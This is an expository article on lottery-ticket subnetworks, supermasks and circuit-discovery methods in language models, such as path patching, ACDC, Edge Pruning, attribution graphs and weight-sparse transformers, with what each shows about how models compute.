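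A mask that kept only weights that finished large and had not changed sign did better, reaching about 80% accuracy on MNIST. Zhou and colleagues then trained the mask directly, leaving the weights random. They also gave all the weights in a layer the same size and scaled up the remaining weights to compensate for those removed. The MNIST network reached 98.0%, compared with 97.7% when they trained its weights normally, and their deepest CIFAR-10 network reached 76.5%, compared with 78.3%.

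Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet with a method called edge-popup. Each weight stays fixed but has a score that changes during training, and the network runs with only the top-scoring share of weights in each layer. After each batch of images, a weight's score rises if its contribution would push the next neuron in the direction that reduces the error. Scores also change for weights outside the current selection, so those weights can be selected again.

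Ramanujan and colleagues selected 20.6 million of the 69 million weights in a Wide ResNet-50 whose weights were random and untrained. The selected subnetwork classifies 73.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, the same accuracy as ResNet-34, a trained network with 21.8 million weights. Training all of Wide ResNet-50's weights gives 78.1%. The subnetwork is standalone by the strictest test, since all the weights outside it are set to zero.

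Ramanujan and colleagues give a counting argument for why such subnetworks exist. Let q be the tiny probability that a given subnetwork happens to have weights good enough for the task, and let S be the number of subnetworks. Treating the subnetworks as independent, the chance that none of them works is

(1 − q)^S.

S grows so fast as the network gets wider that this chance goes to zero, however small q is.

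*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) turned the idea into a theorem: for any target network with weights of limited size, a large enough random network contains a subnetwork with roughly the same accuracy. *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* (2020) describes the simplest argument for this. For each of the target's neurons in turn, from the input to the output, random neurons are drawn until one computes nearly the same thing, and the rest are pruned.

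This needs an enormous number of neurons. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) reports that, for a target of width d and depth l and an allowed error of ε, the first theorem required a random network whose width grows roughly as d⁵l²/ε². Ignoring constants, a target 100 neurons wide and 5 layers deep, with an error of 0.1, would need a random network 25 trillion neurons wide.

*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* needs a far smaller random network because it builds each connection of the target from several random ones. Suppose the target has a connection of strength 0.35, and the random network offers five paths between the same two points, with strengths 0.61, −0.34, 0.22, −0.75 and 0.48. No single path is close to 0.35, but keeping the first, fourth and fifth gives 0.61 − 0.75 + 0.48 = 0.34. Five paths allow 32 possible selections, and each extra path doubles that number,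 so a few more paths greatly reduce the error. According to the summary in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), the random network then has to be only twice as deep as the target, and wider by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the target's size. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) lists similar proofs for convolutional networks, the usual design for images.

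The theorems guarantee that a good mask exists but give no practical way to find it. Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Scoring*, call subnetworks that work without weight training "strong" tickets, and those that need it "weak" ones. They blame edge-popup's failures largely on the need to fix in advance what share of each layer to keep, with no theory for choosing the shares. Their method gives each layer as many dummy scores as it has weights, pools them with the real scores, and keeps the top half of the pool. A layer keeps few weights if most of them score below the dummies, so its share adjusts during the search.

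On FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, Christopherson and colleagues report 82.7% accuracy for a version of their method and 77.7% for edge-popup. Both were meant to keep 10% of the weights, but their method kept 18.7%. In the run where it did keep 10%, it got 78.0%, about the same as edge-popup, so its advantage is mostly convenience. They also used the ordinary lottery ticket procedure to find masks that keep 10% of the weights, then applied those masks to the untrained network. Accuracy was 64.2%, so even a mask meant for a weak ticket can classify most of the pictures correctly before any retraining.

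### Training a subnetwork in place

The third claim came from work on language models. Developers usually train a model on a large amount of text and then fine-tune it, or train it further for particular tasks. A common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed effectively the same. They then repeated the fine-tuning with two training methods, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models were almost identical to the first ones and did at least as well on the tests.

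Mukherjee and colleagues point out that a sparse change doesn't make a sparse model. This result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a small subnetwork learned the new skill. The mask here determines which weights may change, and all the others keep their values and take part in every calculation. In the two earlier claims, the masks determine which weights exist.

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, asked whether it matters which weights are trained. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model with about 1.5 billion weights, on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. In each of 20 runs, they trained a randomly chosen 1% of the weights, about 15 million, and froze the rest. Nearly all the runs matched or beat fine-tuning the whole model on two sets of test problems.

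The masks overlapped no more than they would by chance. The number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either averaged about 0.005. Two random masks of 1% share 0.01% of all the weights and together cover 1.99%, and 0.01 ÷ 1.99 is also about 0.005. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, the weights that changed in runs with two different random seeds overlapped by about 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance. So reinforcement learning tends to change certain weights when all of them are free to move, but it can evidently work without changing those weights.

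Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that each step of this kind of training changes the model's behaviour in only a few independent ways, about 44 in one of their smaller models, and that almost any large set of weights can produce those changes. The idea is plausible, but it doesn't explain why performance fell sharply when they trained 0.01% of the weights, which in that model is still about 49,000, far more than 44. They also had to use a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) a hundred times higher than for full fine-tuning, and more of the runs collapsed. They tested no model with more than 1.5 billion weights.

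None of these 20 tickets can run on its own. The other 99% of the model processed the problem, did most of the calculation and produced the answer, so every trained weight received live activations. This also explains why random masks succeed here and fail in ResNet-50, where the subnetwork had to learn the whole task by itself. The 15 million changed weights could be copied out, but they are only corrections to the full model and don't work without it.

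### What a working mask is evidence of

A trained mask can find a subnetwork of a language model that does a task with everything else set to zero, even if the model's training didn't build a small program for that task. The supermasks show that the search for the mask can supply the ability. The random Wide ResNet-50 had not been trained on photographs, so its subnetwork's ability to classify them came from that search, which used the labelled photographs. There are about 2 to the power of 61 million ways to choose 30% of 69 million weights, so the choice of mask can carry as much information as 61 million yes-or-no answers.

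The existence proofs support the same point more generally because they hold for any target network. A large enough random network contains subnetworks that approximate a digit reader and a network that sorts the same digits by a meaningless rule, even though it has learned neither task. Experimenters have also trained masks that make a trained language model do a nonsense task.

A mask is better evidence of what a model learned in training when the search for it had fewer options. Keeping fewer weights limits the search, and in Christopherson and colleagues' experiments edge-popup's accuracy fell from 77.7% to 60.6% when it could keep only 5% of the weights instead of 10%. But there are still about 2 to the power of 20 million ways to keep 0.2% of a billion weights. It makes a much bigger difference whether the mask covers single weights or whole components. A mask over GPT-2 small's heads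 and MLPs has just 156 entries, and a search has little chance of creating a new program with so few yes-or-no choices. By this measure, the pieces that García-Carrasco and colleagues cut from GPT-2 small by removing whole components are better evidence of what the model learned than a subnetwork selected weight by weight, like Chang and Bergen's for bigrams.

A direct check for masks over single weights is to run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the search does equally well there, the subnetwork is not evidence of what the model learned in training. If it does much worse, training must have supplied something that the mask could not, although this may only be weights from which the mask can build a mechanism, rather than the mechanism itself.

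## Circuits studied inside the running model

Much of what researchers know about how language models work internally comes from running the whole trained model, changing a few of its intermediate values, and seeing how the prediction changes. Wang and colleagues used this method to trace how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John.

### The name circuit in GPT-2 small

In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John appears twice, so the next word should be Mary, the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, by an average of 3.56 logits. Wang and colleagues used this gap to measure how well the model does the task.

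Activation patching, the basic experiment, needs a second prompt. It has the same template but three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to", so no name occurs twice and there is no right answer. The experiment has three steps:

1. Run the model on the three-name prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on the Mary-and-John prompt, but overwrite the output of the head under test with the stored one.
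3. Let the later layers compute as usual, and see how far the gap between the two names has shrunk.

If the gap shrinks a lot, the head was supplying something that differs between the prompts, such as which name occurs twice. Features the prompts share, such as the grammar and the cue that a name comes next, stay in place, so a head that contributes only to these shared features will look useless.

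A head can affect the output directly or by changing what later heads do, and plain activation patching doesn't separate the two effects. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which measures the effect of one head on one receiver, such as the final stream or the input of another head. It takes four runs of the model. The first two store the heads' outputs on the two prompts. The third processes the Mary-and-John prompt with the sending head set to its three-name output and all other heads frozen at their normal outputs, and records the resulting value at the receiver. The fourth sets the receiver to that value and lets everything after it compute normally.

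The team began at the output and worked backwards. Three heads in the last few layers directly raised Mary's score. They put 59% of their attention on the right name, on average, and a test of their weights showed that they copy almost any name they attend to. The next question was which earlier heads made them attend to Mary instead of John, and so on towards the input. The search ended with 26 heads in seven classes:

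| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | Also signal the repetition, using what the Previous Token heads wrote |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from John |
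| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to Mary and copy the name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Mostly idle, but supply the name if the Name Movers are disabled |

The S-Inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Reversing only the name signal reduced the gap in favour of Mary from 3.55 to 1.77, and reversing only the position signal reduced it to −0.99. Reversing both reduced it to −3.16, so the model favoured John almost as strongly as it had favoured Mary.

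To test the whole circuit, they kept the 26 heads running at the positions where each is part of the circuit, and replaced all other head outputs with averages for the same template and position. They took the averages over three-name prompts, because averages over the ordinary prompts would have kept the information that one name occurs twice. The gap fell by only 0.46, to 87% of its original size.

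The count of 26 heads leaves out a lot of machinery, though. Wang and colleagues never ablated the MLPs in this test. Knocking out any single MLP after the first did little harm, but knocking out all the later ones together made the model fail. They also looked for sets of heads whose removal would hurt the circuit much more than the full model, or the reverse. With the worst set they found removed, the circuit and the full model differed by 3.09 logits, so the circuit is missing parts that the model can use.

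### Automated search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with every connection in the model and visits the components in order from the output back to the input. At each component, it replaces the value on each incoming connection, one at a time, with the value from a partner prompt. If this increases the gap between the resulting predictions and the full model's by less than a set threshold, the algorithm permanently removes the connection. Otherwise it restores it.

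One test of the ACDC algorithm used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. The algorithm was less dependable on other tasks, where its results varied a lot with the choice of partner prompts and, in one case, with the order in which it tried the connections.

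Testing connections singly is also slow. On 200 sentences of the Mary-and-John kind, ACDC took more than five hours on one graphics processor, according to *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. That paper's own method took 46 minutes, and its circuit's predictions were much closer to the full model's. Edge Pruning trains a mask over all the connections at once. Each connection gets an adjustable number z between 0 and 1, and passes on

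z × (output on the real prompt) + (1 − z) × (output on the partner prompt).

Training pushes as many of these numbers as possible towards 0 while keeping the predictions close to the full model's. A final step then rounds each number to 0 or 1.

This was fast enough to find two circuits in CodeLlama-13B, a model for computer code with 13 billion weights. Both circuits evaluate expressions like "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". One came from prompts that gave an instruction, and the other from prompts that gave three worked examples.

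| | Connections | Accuracy with an instruction | Accuracy with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Circuit found with the instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Circuit found with worked examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |

Both circuits leave out more than 99.96% of the connections and lose less than three percentage points on the prompts they came from.

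### Few connections, but no smaller program

With so little left, one might expect these circuits to run thousands of times faster than CodeLlama-13B. In fact they need more computation than the full model. The input to each component is

kept outputs, from the real prompt + removed outputs, from the partner prompt.

Nearly all the terms are in the second group, and getting them requires running the full model on the partner prompt before the circuit can process the real one. In that second run, each component needs its own mixture of real and copied values, so the software has to store every earlier output separately instead of keeping one running sum.

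The percentage also counts connections, which have no weights. The weights are in the heads and MLPs, and a head with only one remaining connection may still need all of its weights. Deleting 99.96% of the connections can therefore leave most of the model's weights in use.

The copied values may also contribute to the circuit's performance, since they keep whatever the two prompts have in common. Edge Pruning uses a partner prompt that differs from the real one by a small change that alters the answer. The 1,041 connections therefore show where the model processes that difference, but they don't include everything it needs to evaluate an expression. This is consistent with the poor results García-Carrasco and colleagues got when they simply deleted everything outside a known circuit.

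### Tracing one prompt through a substitute model

Heads and MLPs each do many unrelated jobs, so a circuit drawn in these units can be hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, used smaller units called features. A feature is a learned pattern of activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as being in the middle of an acronym.

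They begin by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs with only a few features active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs, and keeping the original attention layers, gives a substitute model. For an 18-layer test model, the best substitute predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. (The team had left out prompts that the original model found easy.)

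A substitute that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer. For each prompt under study, the team therefore also runs the original model and copies three things from it:

- the attention weights, which fix how much each head draws on each position
- the scaling factors in layer normalisation
- an error term for each MLP output, equal to the true output minus the transcoder's version.

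The corrected substitute now gives exactly the original's output on this prompt. That agreement is guaranteed by the error terms, so it is no evidence that the features are the right ones. Fixing the attention weights and scaling factors has another benefit, which is that each feature's input becomes a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms:

contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t.

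In an attribution graph, each contribution is an arrow. The full graph may have millions of arrows, so the team prunes it, typically to a tenth of the nodes, which loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains. The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this prompt has three main paths, which run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote each word's first letter, to the answer.

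The graph doesn't explain the parts it borrows from the full model, which are the error terms and the attention patterns. An error term has no inputs in the graph, so its causes can't be traced. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and the team couldn't trace why the model refused. The graph also doesn't show why an attention head attends to a particular position. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but leaves out the step in which a head picks out that position because the word before it was also "Aunt".

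An attribution graph therefore depends on the full model even more than Wang and colleagues' circuit does. It describes the model's computation on a single prompt, and each new prompt requires new attention weights and error terms from the original model. The graph is also a hypothesis, since a transcoder can produce the right outputs through a different computation from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues check their graphs by changing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, which is good support for individual steps. The graphs' predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers after the change.

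Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other groups have since replicated and extended the method, and published the work on the website Neuronpedia. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traces the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. It reports that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. Removing the transcoder eliminates one source of error, but Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons harder to interpret than transcoder features.

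### How the surroundings change a part's measured role

When researchers remove a part of a model to find out what it contributes, the rest of the model may behave differently. Suppose a head adds 2 to the score of the right answer, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5. Later parts must have made up the other 1.5, which researchers call self-repair.

Some parts of a model compensate when others are disabled, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. When Wang and colleagues disabled the Name Movers, one of the Negative Name Movers began to raise Mary's score instead of lowering it. The team suspected that the cause was dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so rewards redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported the same kind of compensation between whole attention layers when a model recalls facts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024)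 measured it head by head in Pythia-1B, on a million tokens of ordinary training text. Parts further along in the model compensated for many of the heads in the later layers, but never completely.

Because of self-repair, a head can seem unimportant in the full model but essential in a circuit where the experimenter has ablated its backups. Both measurements are valid, but they test the head under different conditions, so a claim that a head "matters" for a task is incomplete unless it specifies which other components were active.

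Scores for whole circuits also depend on how the circuits are tested. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. They then retested the Mary-and-John circuit, whose published score was 87%. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score. Using activations from a three-name prompt instead of averages lowered it, as did treating all token positions alike. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues had proposed, with specific connections at specific positions, scored well over 100%.

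The score also depends on whether the gaps are averaged before or after they are turned into percentages. Suppose the full model's gaps on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging the gaps first gives 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps first. Miller and colleagues calculated the percentages first and got much higher scores, with a few single prompts scoring tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore average 87% and still behave quite differently from the model on many prompts.

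### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

A circuit could pass all these tests and still describe a task poorly if it changes from one example to the next or also appears for all other tasks. Li and Subramani tested for both problems on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models with up to four billion weights. They used two automatic methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate the effect of patching each part without a separate run for each one.

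For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the example's circuit is the top-scoring 10% of parts. The task's circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of the examples' circuits. Consistency is how much of a typical example's circuit the task's circuit covers. Specificity is measured by removing the task's own circuit, then each of the other five tasks' circuits, and comparing the losses in accuracy.

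| | Heads and whole MLPs | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that recurs (EAP-IG / RelP) | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit, in percentage points (EAP-IG / RelP) | 0.7 / 5.4 | 29.4 / 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLPs thus recur reliably but are not very specific to their tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. Addition was a partial exception. Removing the components that were in its circuit but not in another task's reduced accuracy on addition by 95%, compared with 25% for the other tasks. Circuits of neurons are more specific, but very few of their neurons recur. The Mary-and-John task was an exception to this specificity, since removing its neuron circuit did not affect its accuracy.

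The results held when Li and Subramani replaced zeros with averages, and features in one model, Gemma-2-2B, behaved much like neurons. But the choice of search method mattered a great deal. Overlap here is the number of parts two circuits share, divided by the number in at least one of them. For circuits made of heads and MLPs, the overlap is 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks, but only 0.23 between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task.

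I am less sure how to interpret the low recurrence of neurons. A circuit with 10% of the neurons in these models contains between about 23,000 and 35,000. If a task needs only a hundred or so, as subject-verb agreement seems to, then most neurons in each example's circuit are unnecessary, and there is no reason to expect those to recur. Smaller circuits also showed low recurrence, but even the smallest, at 1%, contained more than 2,000 neurons. The finding that neuron circuits are specific is harder to explain away, because it rests on the effects of removing them.

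Another possible reason for low recurrence is that the examples of a task don't all use the same mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first showed that the usual search would miss this. They mixed addition and entity binding tasks in equal parts and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in a given box. A circuit that scores 1 does as well as the full model.

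| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is mostly a combination of two circuits, although it looks like an excellent account of one task. Of its connections, 15% come only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit, and 28% from both.

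Rai and colleagues then tested variants of individual tasks, for example by adding a third person to the Mary-and-John sentences or asking about a different box. They compared 136 pairs of variants in three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. For entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

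The seven pairs are the best evidence that a model can use several mechanisms for what looks like one task. A one-way failure may only mean that the harder variant needs everything the easier one does and more. Rai and colleagues also tried to find such divisions automatically, by grouping examples in which similar connections mattered. Their method separated the variants in all seven pairs, but for the other pairs, the circuits from its groups were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

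Li and Subramani found that removing one task's components hurts other tasks just as much, while Rai and colleagues found that one task's circuit can't do another task. These findings could both be true if tasks share most of their components but connect them differently. The first study removed components, so it would detect the sharing, while the second kept only selected connections, so it would detect the differences in how they connect. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same models and tasks.

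### Parts that work through other parts

Some parts of a circuit can only be understood in place. The S-Inhibition heads, for example, write a signal that changes where the Name Movers attend, but don't produce a name themselves. The most important part of that signal is a position in the sentence, which is useless unless another head attends there. An S-Inhibition head tested alone would therefore appear to do nothing. An extracted piece could include both kinds of head, but researchers would still have to study them together to learn what either one does.

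Other parts matter because something has switched them off. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that promote declining to answer. Features for familiar names suppress these refusal features. To explain why the model makes up an answer about somebody, we need to know why the refusal features were inactive. A graph of active features leaves them out, so the team compared prompts about known and unknown people to find them.

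Knowing how the parts interact can also help predict how the full model will behave. Since the name circuit works by detecting repetition, Wang and colleagues reasoned that repeating both names should disrupt it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They admit that somebody could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

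## Working pieces extracted from trained language models

Wang and colleagues' name circuit runs on averages from a few sentence templates, and the circuits in CodeLlama-13B run only while the full model processes a partner prompt. Some researchers have tried to discard the rest of the model and have produced pieces that someone could save to a file and run. Most of these pieces do very little, and each keeps more of the original model than a reader would guess from the published percentages.

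### One-task pieces of GPT-2 small

García-Carrasco and colleagues wanted smaller, faster models for single tasks. Deleting everything outside a known circuit had failed, so they searched anew for the components to keep. Their algorithm works through GPT-2 small from the last layer to the first and removes each component whose removal raises the KL divergence from the full model's predictions by less than a threshold. KL divergence is 0 when two sets of predicted probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. The search can cover the attention heads alone or the MLPs as well. It requires no training and uses 150 to 250 prompts per task.

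Other researchers had already found circuits for all three tasks by hand. One is the Mary-and-John task. The greater-than task is the one about the years of a war, on which Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC. In the acronym task, the model supplies the last letter after "The Chief Executive Officer (CE". The results are averages over five runs:

| Task | Parts the search could remove | Weights removed | Accuracy | Hand-found heads that survived |
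|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Heads | 32.65% | 100% | 37.5% |
| Greater-than | Heads and MLPs | 82.77% | 99.84% | 25.0% |
| Mary and John | Heads | 28.66% | 100% | 57.4% |
| Mary and John | Heads and MLPs | 72.31% | 96.53% | 35.7% |
| Acronyms | Heads | 32.88% | 99.92% | 20.0% |
| Acronyms | Heads and MLPs | 63.70% | 78.64% | 40.0% |

One acronym piece kept all of GPT-2 small's MLPs and just two of its 144 heads. Each head has 196,608 weights, so removing the other 142 takes away 27.9 million of the model's 84.9 million weights, or 32.9%. The twelve MLPs contain the other two thirds of the weights, so the search can remove much more when it can also delete MLPs. The smallest greater-than piece has about 14.6 million weights left, enough for three MLPs and two or three heads.

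These totals leave out the embeddings, which every piece keeps. GPT-2 small's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens with 768 numbers each, which adds nearly 39 million weights. With embeddings, the greater-than piece has about 54 million weights and the full model about 124 million, so the piece is about 57% smaller than the full model, compared with 83% when embeddings are left out.

Greater-than has the best score for its size, but the score is weak evidence because the starting years in the prompts never end in anything above 98, so a piece that always answered "99" would be right every time. García-Carrasco and colleagues noticed the problem when some pieces made by replacing removed parts with zeros jumped to 100% accuracy when almost everything had been removed. The threshold gives some protection, because a constant answer is far from the full model's predictions. But it limits only the drift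 that each removal adds, and many small changes can still add up to a large one.

The Mary-and-John piece can't succeed by always giving the same answer. García-Carrasco and colleagues also trained new transformers of about the same size to imitate GPT-2 small's outputs, again with few prompts. These got about 2% of the Mary-and-John sentences right and 11% to 13% of the acronyms. A new network would learn little from so few prompts, so outperforming these transformers is an easy test for a compression method. The comparison is still good evidence that the pieces' abilities came from GPT-2 small and that the prompts only helped to locate them.

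The pieces contain few of the heads in the circuits found by hand. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that some of those heads contribute very little and that others can be replaced by an average. Their prompts may be another reason. These Mary-and-John sentences all follow one template, "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [place]. [B] gave a [object] to", in which the right name always comes second, so a piece that copied the second name would get every sentence right. Wang and colleagues had found that the heads which steer attention away from the repeated name rely mainly on its position. That position never changes in this template, so a stored average could replace those heads' output.

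The pieces also depend heavily on those averages. When García-Carrasco and colleagues used zeros instead on the acronym task, they could remove only about 20% of the weights before accuracy collapsed. With averages, the heads-only acronym piece beat the full model by about nine percentage points. This may be because averages over acronym prompts already indicate that a capital letter comes next, so the piece only has to choose the letter.

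### Bigram subnetworks

Chang and Bergen's bigram subnetworks run with the rest of the model set to zero instead of to averages, and they work on any text. To score a subnetwork, Chang and Bergen compute the surprisal of each actual next token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the subnetwork gives it, and correlate these surprisals with those from a table of bigram frequencies.

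The subnetwork's correlation with bigrams stops improving at roughly 10 million weights, whether the full model has 70 million weights or a billion. Far fewer weights are enough for a good imitation: in Pythia 1B, 1,378,087 weights, or 0.17% of those outside the embeddings, give a correlation of 0.959. The full model's correlation is only 0.632 because it uses much more of the text than the current token.

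Most of the selected weights are in MLPs, with the largest group in the first layer. In that layer, the full model's activations change sharply, from resembling the current token to being closer to the model's prediction of the next token. The bigram subnetworks reproduce this change much better than random subnetworks of the same size.

Deleting the same 0.17% of weights from the full model ruins its output, which becomes one frequent token repeated. Deleting the same number of random weights, distributed the same way across layers, has almost no effect. Chang and Bergen also trained masks to imitate the full model's predictions with as few weights as possible. One mask kept 0.93% of Pythia 1B's weights, including 38% of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance.

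So the selected weights matter to the model. Whether training built a bigram program out of them is harder to say, because Chang and Bergen found equally good subnetworks in layers that had never been trained:

| Layers | Embeddings | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, masked | Trained | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Random, masked | Trained | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
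| Random, masked | Random | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| All zero | Trained | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |

With trained embeddings, a mask over random layers does about as well as a mask over trained ones. The embeddings evidently contain most of the information needed for bigram prediction, and the mask only has to select a route through the layers from input to output. In Pythia 1B, replacing all the layers with a single fitted matrix gives 0.936.

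This control is incomplete because its masks were not trained to be small, and such masks typically keep about half of the weights. Smaller masks do worse on an untrained network than on a trained one, but in that comparison the embeddings were untrained as well. Nobody has yet tested a mask that keeps 0.17% of the weights in random layers between trained embeddings. Until somebody does, the deletion results are the better evidence. They show that the subnetwork's weights are important to the model's predictions in general, which is a weaker claim than that those weights compute bigrams in the full model. Chang and Bergen don't claim that the full model makes bigram predictions on the way to its answer.

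### Models trained to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a team at OpenAI changed how models are trained rather than how to search them for subnetworks. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept over the first half of training, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

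They tested the models on 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task they trained a mask over nodes. A node is a single neuron, a single channel in an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream. The mask assigns each node an adjustable number and keeps the node if that number is positive. This rule is a step function, which has no slope for training to follow, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. Training reduces task error and the number of nodes kept at the same time.

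The team fixed each deleted node at its average value over the whole training text. These circuits are therefore standalone, and the averages contain nothing specific to the task. The team looked for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The circuits tended to be over- or underconfident, so as a last step the team fitted a scale and a shift to the output scores.

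At any given loss, circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit from a model badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

The clearest example closes strings. Python accepts single or double quotation marks around a string, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The team traced the whole circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

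1. An MLP near the input produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. The detector signal is positive for both kinds of mark. The type signal is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the detector signal to decide where to attend, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the type signal from there to the current position. A positive value raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative value raises that of the single one.

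An attention head normally also uses the current token to decide where to attend, but here that input hardly matters. Holding it constant across all the training text increased the model's loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero.

Huang and colleagues had recovered programs from transformers that each learned a single skill. The model with the quote circuit had to predict all kinds of Python code, yet training still produced a tiny mechanism that works when the rest of the model is held constant. The circuit is not fully separate, because its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which it uses only nine.

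Other circuits are more complicated. One tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. An attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and a later head uses the name to look the value up. The two heads use seven channels with 100 connections in total, and the team thinks the circuit would be hard to understand without examples of the task. A circuit for counting nested brackets uses six main channels with 283 connections, and the team left another 59 minor components out of its description. The team chose all three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each, including time spent removing surplus nodes by hand. Drori, who replicated the method in 2026, argues that such circuits may be easy to read but still unfaithful.

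Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary, dense models of the same ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. The team expects sparse models never to match the efficiency of dense ones, and has begun to train sparse models that mirror existing dense models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

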